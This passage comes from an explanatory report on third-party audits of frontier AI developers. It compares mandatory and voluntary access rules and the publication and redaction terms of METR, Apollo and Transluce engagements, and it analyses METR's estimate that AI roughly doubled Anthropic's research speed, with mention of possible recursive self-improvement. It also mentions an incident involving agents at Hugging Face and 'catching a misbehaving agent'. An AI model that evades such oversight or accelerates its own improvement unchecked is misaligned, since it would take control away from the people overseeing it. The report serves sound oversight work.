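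In return, developers would get a single national rule. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says the bill would stop states from imposing new requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing or incident reporting. It lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of such laws. If the federal audits proved weak, states could not require stronger ones.

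Congress could also have the government itself audit models. A 2025 bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* would have the Department of Energy test models by attacking them and, where feasible, arrange independent assessments. A developer that refused to take part could not release its model, and would pay at least $1 million a day if it released the model anyway.

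### The White House's voluntary arrangements

The White House has preferred to ask companies for access rather than require it. In August 2026 it briefed a few companies on the framework for its voluntary pre-release reviews, which it decided not to publish. Nolan (2026) reports some of the terms in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, based on accounts from people familiar with the framework. Under these terms, companies should submit models as close to launch as possible. The models stay in high-security environments that log access in detail, and the company's own employees may face limits on using them. The framework seems to exclude models with downloadable weights.

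Testing a nearly finished model avoids the problem METR had with GPT-4, whose final version it never saw. But the framework gives access only to officials and "trusted partners", and outsiders don't know who those partners are. There is also no published penalty for a developer that refuses.

People who disagree about regulation have criticised the secrecy. Semafor reported worries in the industry that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer, because they knew too little about the process. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to release the framework, and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act.

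On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) made a promise to private auditors by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said the companies' boards are supposed to review the auditors' reports independently (IANS, 2026, *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence*).

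According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. This assessment is limited because a system can work as intended and still cause harm. The health program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted costs, as its designers intended, but it still sent less help to Black patients.

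The Accord set no deadlines, but the companies have since agreed on some. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company will hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026. By the end of January 2027, the companies should have minimum standards for their technical controls, and they aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, and none of the published commitments specifies what the auditors may see.

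Seven companies made similar but even vaguer safety commitments to President Biden in 2023. Some called for third-party oversight, but O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

The government can still put pressure on companies that break a voluntary promise. In October the task force that oversees the Accord told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A company that sells to the government or hopes to influence future rules may take such a warning seriously, but an auditor can't enforce the warning in court.

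### Mandatory and voluntary access compared

| Rule | Timing | Depth | Who picks the auditor | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA audit | Every year | All relevant data, premises and answers to questions | The company, within independence rules | Fine of up to 6% of turnover |
| DSA researcher access | After a regulator approves the request | Data needed to study systemic risks in the EU | Researchers apply and the regulator vets them | Fine of up to 6% of turnover |
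| EU AI Act | When the AI Office asks | Documents, the model and source code | The AI Office | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Local Law 144 | Every year | Whatever the employer or vendor provides | The employer, or often the vendor | No penalty for refusing the auditor; using an unaudited tool costs up to $1,500 a day |
| FRONTIER Act (not yet law) | Yearly audit; continuous verification for the largest developers | Records, staff and systems | The developer, from a licensed list for verification | Up to $1 million a day, or a court order |
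| White House review | Up to 30 days before release | A nearly final model | The government | No published penalty |
| Accord | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | Not specified in the published commitments | The company | No published penalty |

A legal duty doesn't always put heavy pressure on a developer. At a penalty of $1 million a day, a developer with a turnover of $100 billion could violate one provision of the FRONTIER Act for more than eight years before it owed as much as the AI Act's maximum fine. A court order is probably a stronger threat than the penalty.

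Developers have sometimes voluntarily given auditors deeper access than any of these laws require. Anthropic gave METR's team access within about five weeks of promising it, while the Commission took two years to fine X for obstructing researchers. But developers can also stop giving voluntary access, as Anthropic did when it declined to submit new models to the British AI Security Institute.

A developer that expects a bad result can decline a voluntary audit but not a mandatory one, so mandates matter most for developers that would not volunteer. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, and wants independent institutes with their own funding and computing power to do the testing.

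### The case against mandates

Some opponents think the burden on American companies would be too great. In CGTN (2026), the Trump adviser David Sacks calls unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America" and presents it as a handicap in the race with China. A delay of a few weeks before each release could matter when a leading model may stay ahead for only a few months. The objection is weaker against audits that run alongside development, as the FRONTIER Act's verification would, because they need not delay a release unless the verifier finds an imminent danger.

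Others fear that audits would turn into licences. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the White House's secret framework a "de facto licensing regime" even though it is voluntary. Smaller developers worry that customers will prefer "government-approved" models from large companies. If audits were mandatory and the rules were published, these developers would at least know what they had to do, and the FRONTIER Act's audits do not apply to developers that spend less than $1 billion. But the largest companies could still afford compliance most easily, and could shape the standards that smaller rivals later have to meet.

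Laws can also mandate audits before anyone knows how to do them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that OpenAI's blueprint for federal law relies on third-party audits and severe-risk evaluations whose methods do not yet exist. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and there is no agreed way to calculate either. Under pressure to produce an answer, auditors might settle for something easy to count, as New York City did with its impact ratios.

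This is a strong argument against requiring auditors to certify that a model is safe, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to give auditors access, because auditors are unlikely to develop better methods for examining records they have never seen. A legislature could require access first, have auditors report what they checked and what they could not check, and wait to set a passing standard until the methods exist.

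## What the auditor may publish

Even an audit with full access to a developer's information may teach the public nothing if the developer can block the report. Suppose auditors examine ten systems and find serious faults in three. If the developers of those three block the reports, the public will see only the seven favourable ones. A customer could not tell whether a system without a report had failed its audit or had never been audited.

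In a voluntary engagement, the two sides usually settle these limits in an agreement before the work starts.

### Approval, redaction and silence

Some agreements have given the auditor no right to publish, as with METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude. Others let the auditor release a report only with the developer's prior approval. METR accepted this condition in 2025, when it reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether a malicious user could retrain gpt-oss to be dangerous.

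METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. One of METR's most urgent recommendations was that OpenAI give clear criteria for classing a model as high-risk. METR considered this only partly addressed, and in explaining why, it compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft. OpenAI treats drafts as confidential, so it asked METR to remove the comparison. METR removed it, disclosed the deletion and wrote that its conclusions had not changed. Readers therefore know that the draft and the paper differed on this point, but they don't know how.

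A redaction right is narrower because it lets the developer remove particular information but not stop the report. Its scope depends on the wording. A right to remove "any non-public information" could cover almost anything an auditor learns. If the lender's auditor finds a gap of 8 points, the lender might claim the right under that wording to delete the number, because it is non-public until the report comes out.

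The auditor may also have a right to disclose that redaction occurred. METR now opens its reports with a redaction summary. In the Frontier Risk Report on four developers, METR wrote that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. When other important material has been removed, METR calls the summary "qualified", the term financial auditors use for an opinion limited by missing evidence.

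A silent exit lets a company leave an assessment without anyone announcing it. In a formal attestation, the company officially confirms something its staff told the auditor so that the auditor can publish it.

| Engagement | What the company can remove | What the auditor can say about removals | Another important term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report pilot | Any non-public information about itself | METR noted only the removals it judged highly relevant to its conclusions | Silent exit until the company approved the use of its information |
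| Hugging Face investigation | Any non-public information | METR and OpenAI agreed on wording where they could, and METR stated whether anything important was left undescribed | METR could describe the scope and main terms |
| METR at Anthropic (November assessment) | Any non-public information | That Anthropic removed something, and whether findings depended heavily on it | Anthropic could decline individual requests for access |
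| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How removals affect the conclusions and readers' ability to judge them | Apollo needs attestation, or its own proof, to publish what staff say |

The pilot's terms protected the public least against a company with something to hide, because they allowed a silent exit. Apollo Research's terms are the most explicit about bad news. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of questions it could not assess. Apollo calls its right to explain its working conditions "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement.

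The attestation rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be wrong and a company's official confirmation is stronger evidence than a casual remark. But OpenAI is least likely to confirm remarks that contradict its own account, and these are a large part of the reason for talking to staff. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. That would at least show readers where the disagreement is, although it might also help OpenAI guess who had spoken.

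EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at the AI safety group Nightingale said the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding. Without a right to discuss the conditions of its access, Apollo might have had to publish an inconclusive report without explaining why it was inconclusive.

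Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce keeps editorial control of its report and will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. Nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an unreleased model, so under these terms METR could have published very little about them.

Transluce's full, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is a useful compromise because committee members can question management about findings that competitors never see. Customers and the public still have to rely on the committee to act.

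### METR's assessment of 5 November 2026

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the clearest test so far of how redaction affects a report. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. Brinsa reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

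Its main public evidence was a score that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed. METR compared how fast the score rose in two periods:

speed-up = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025

The result was 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic's models gained in one year roughly what they would previously have gained in two. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered it to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

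A year of work produces about 13 months of progress at the old pace if the speedup is 1.1 times, and almost three years' worth if it is 2.9 times. Benchmarks alone aren't enough to determine which figure is closer, and METR also used evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team settled on about twice the old pace, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and it confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. If the rate of progress doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. The 80 per cent figure is much less certain than the speed-up itself. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

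Most people will have seen this finding as a single number. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Scripps News, summarised it by saying that development was around twice as fast as a year earlier.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions, but most of the key evidence was redacted. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

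The effect of redaction is clearest in METR's finding about bottlenecks, which are steps that AI can't yet speed up and that would slow everything else down. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Readers therefore have a conclusion without the reasoning on whether the speed-up will continue, which matters more for policy than whether it is 1.9 or 1.7.

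Anthropic's reason is plausible. An explanation of what makes its research faster might fit in a paragraph, and a rival could use it immediately. If the rival sped up too, the danger METR was trying to measure would grow. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Redactions can distort the public evidence even when each one is justified. Suppose an auditor has ten pieces of evidence, of which seven point to rapid acceleration and three to slow progress. The company removes five of the seven because they would show competitors how to go faster. Readers then see two pieces of evidence for rapid acceleration and three against it. In Anthropic's case, the details that would help rivals most are probably also the best evidence that something is speeding up its research, so the public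 evidence may make the case for acceleration look weaker than it is. Mowshowitz reads the report this way and thinks METR was hinting at a stronger case than it could publish.

METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This helps readers spot such a tilt, which a bare note that "some information has been removed" would not do. Readers can see how much of the evidence for each conclusion is available. They can check a conclusion themselves if they can inspect most of its evidence, and decide how far to trust METR if nearly all of it is missing. Journalists and legislators can also use the table to request specific evidence that was withheld.

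The table can't show how another expert would have interpreted the missing evidence. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Brinsa quotes METR as admitting that readers have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

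There is no sign that Anthropic used its power to hide an embarrassing verdict. On the same day, METR published its doubts about Anthropic's early warning threshold, in a review that described every redaction important to its conclusions. When METR criticised the February risk report in May, it released both its original review and the updated one, and recommended the original, which showed readers a fault that Anthropic was about to fix.

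In its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR also judged the developer's own redactions and found that they were, on balance, justified by the reasons given and accurately marked. Such an outside opinion is useful because otherwise only the company that removes the material says whether the removal was reasonable. According to Brinsa, METR recorded Anthropic's reasons in November but did not endorse them.

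### Unflattering claims

Redaction statements don't cover what an auditor decides to leave out. METR was unusually frank about this in its Frontier Risk Report, admitting that its need for good relations with companies affected smaller decisions as well as the silent exit. METR set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

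Dropping a weak and irrelevant claim is normal good editing. Avoiding comparisons is a greater loss to readers, because a business deciding which company's agents to use would want to know which one supervises them best. The companies also removed some interesting supporting details. METR did not disclose these removals because it had promised to flag only those that mattered greatly to its conclusions. METR itself judged which removals met that standard, and outsiders cannot check its judgement.

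In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's comments to METR went beyond redactions, and METR changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. A change of emphasis can alter what readers remember as much as a redacted paragraph can, but readers can't see that it was made. METR could have shown them the effect of the comments by publishing a list of these changes.

The same report has a good example of how to redact openly. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI let METR publish 30 of them. METR paraphrased some of the others, put each paraphrase in curly brackets, and used angle brackets where it was unsure what the agent had meant. Readers can therefore tell where they are relying on METR's interpretation.

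METR accepted these terms partly because the alternatives were worse. Some earlier agreements had required company approval of the public report, but in the pilot no company could approve or block it. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication only to notify them. In the OpenAI case, METR also wanted companies to keep inviting investigators, and OpenAI's cooperation had given it far more transcripts.

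One reader disputed this reasoning, commenting under METR's summary of the pilot that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. This was probably true in early 2026, when a company could refuse an evaluation and lose little. It should become less true as companies carry out their promises to the White House to hire outside auditors, because they will no longer be able to threaten to go without one. A company could still choose a more obliging auditor, so it would help if all auditors insisted on the same minimum terms.

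### Evidence as well as verdicts

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for demanding more. Ajeya Cotra was one of the METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, but she wrote the piece in a personal capacity. She thinks it is too early to talk about "verifying" developers' safety claims, because most are too vague to prove or disprove. Outside investigators can produce evidence now, and she wants them to publish as much of it as possible.

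She gives three reasons. Developers rarely share safety methods privately, for legal and social reasons, so they learn from what others publish. Scientists outside the companies can't help write safety standards if they don't know what the companies do, and they would probably favour more caution because they gain less from speed. Published evidence also lets people judge the evaluators. If an evaluator reports only a verdict, nobody can tell whether the investigation was thorough or just friendly to the company.

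Cotra's first reason conflicts with Anthropic's, since she wants competitors to read the details and Anthropic removed details to prevent that. Publishing some methods and withholding others would partly resolve the conflict. Every developer should copy a method for catching a misbehaving agent, while Anthropic has both commercial and safety reasons not to share a method for training models faster. But the two can be hard to separate when, as in November, the speed of research is the risk under investigation.

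Cotra concedes that perfect openness is impossible. The Hugging Face report described its methods in an appendix but did not include the prompts or code METR used. She still thinks the report came fairly close, and that a careful reader can interpret the incident about as well as she can. Readers of the November assessment were not in as good a position.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes access from evidence and considers how outside access can produce useful results. METR's two investigations suggest part of an answer. METR had broad access to internal data at Anthropic, more than it expected, and only six days on OpenAI's premises, yet the public can check more of the OpenAI report. Readers therefore can't infer much from an announcement of "employee-like access" about how much evidence they will eventually get.

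Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions in November but accepts them as necessary to get the report at all. He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Congress, like OpenAI's board committee, does not compete with Anthropic, so the company's stated reason for redacting the public version is a much weaker reason to withhold the full version from Congress, though it could still leak.

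Evaluators have started to agree on common terms. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and SecureBio follows practices that expand on AEF-1 for every model it assesses. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance on a Canadian government site, proposes that evaluators be as open as possible by default and publish enough for readers to judge the quality and limits of a test and, where feasible, for other evaluators to repeat it.

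### Clauses to settle before starting

An auditor has most bargaining power before the work begins, while the developer still wants the audit and nobody knows the result. These are the points to agree on in writing:

1. **Control of the text.** The developer may correct facts and request redactions, but it can't approve the report or its conclusions. The agreement should state that the auditor's findings are not the developer's confidential information.
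2. **Grounds for redaction.** List them, for example trade secrets, personal data and security flaws that attackers could use. Exclude embarrassment, as Apollo's terms do.
3. **Describing what is missing.** The auditor may name the kind of evidence removed and explain how much each conclusion depends on it. If the two sides can't agree on the wording, the auditor should at least be able to say so.
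4. **Deadlines.** Set the number of days the developer has to review a draft, after which the auditor may publish. Allow extra time for fixing a security flaw, but set a limit on that too.
5. **Terms and refusals.** The auditor may publish the scope, the access it had, any payment or free credits, and the requests that the developer declined.
6. **Staff.** Decide whether the auditor may quote employees, whether the company has to attest to what they say, and what employees may share without risking their jobs. The OpenAI dismissals show why the last point belongs in writing.
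7. **Unreleased models.** If the auditor will test models that the public can't use, settle whether it can publish the results, at least without naming the model.
8. **The full version.** Name somebody other than management who will receive the unredacted report, such as a board committee or a regulator.
9. **Disputes.** Agree on who decides when the two sides disagree about a redaction. An arbitrator from outside the company would be more independent than the executives and board committee to whom Transluce can appeal.
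10. **Later changes.** The auditor may correct or withdraw a finding after publication if the developer changes the system or new evidence appears.
11. **Withdrawal.** Either side may leave, but the auditor may say that the audit began and that the developer ended it.
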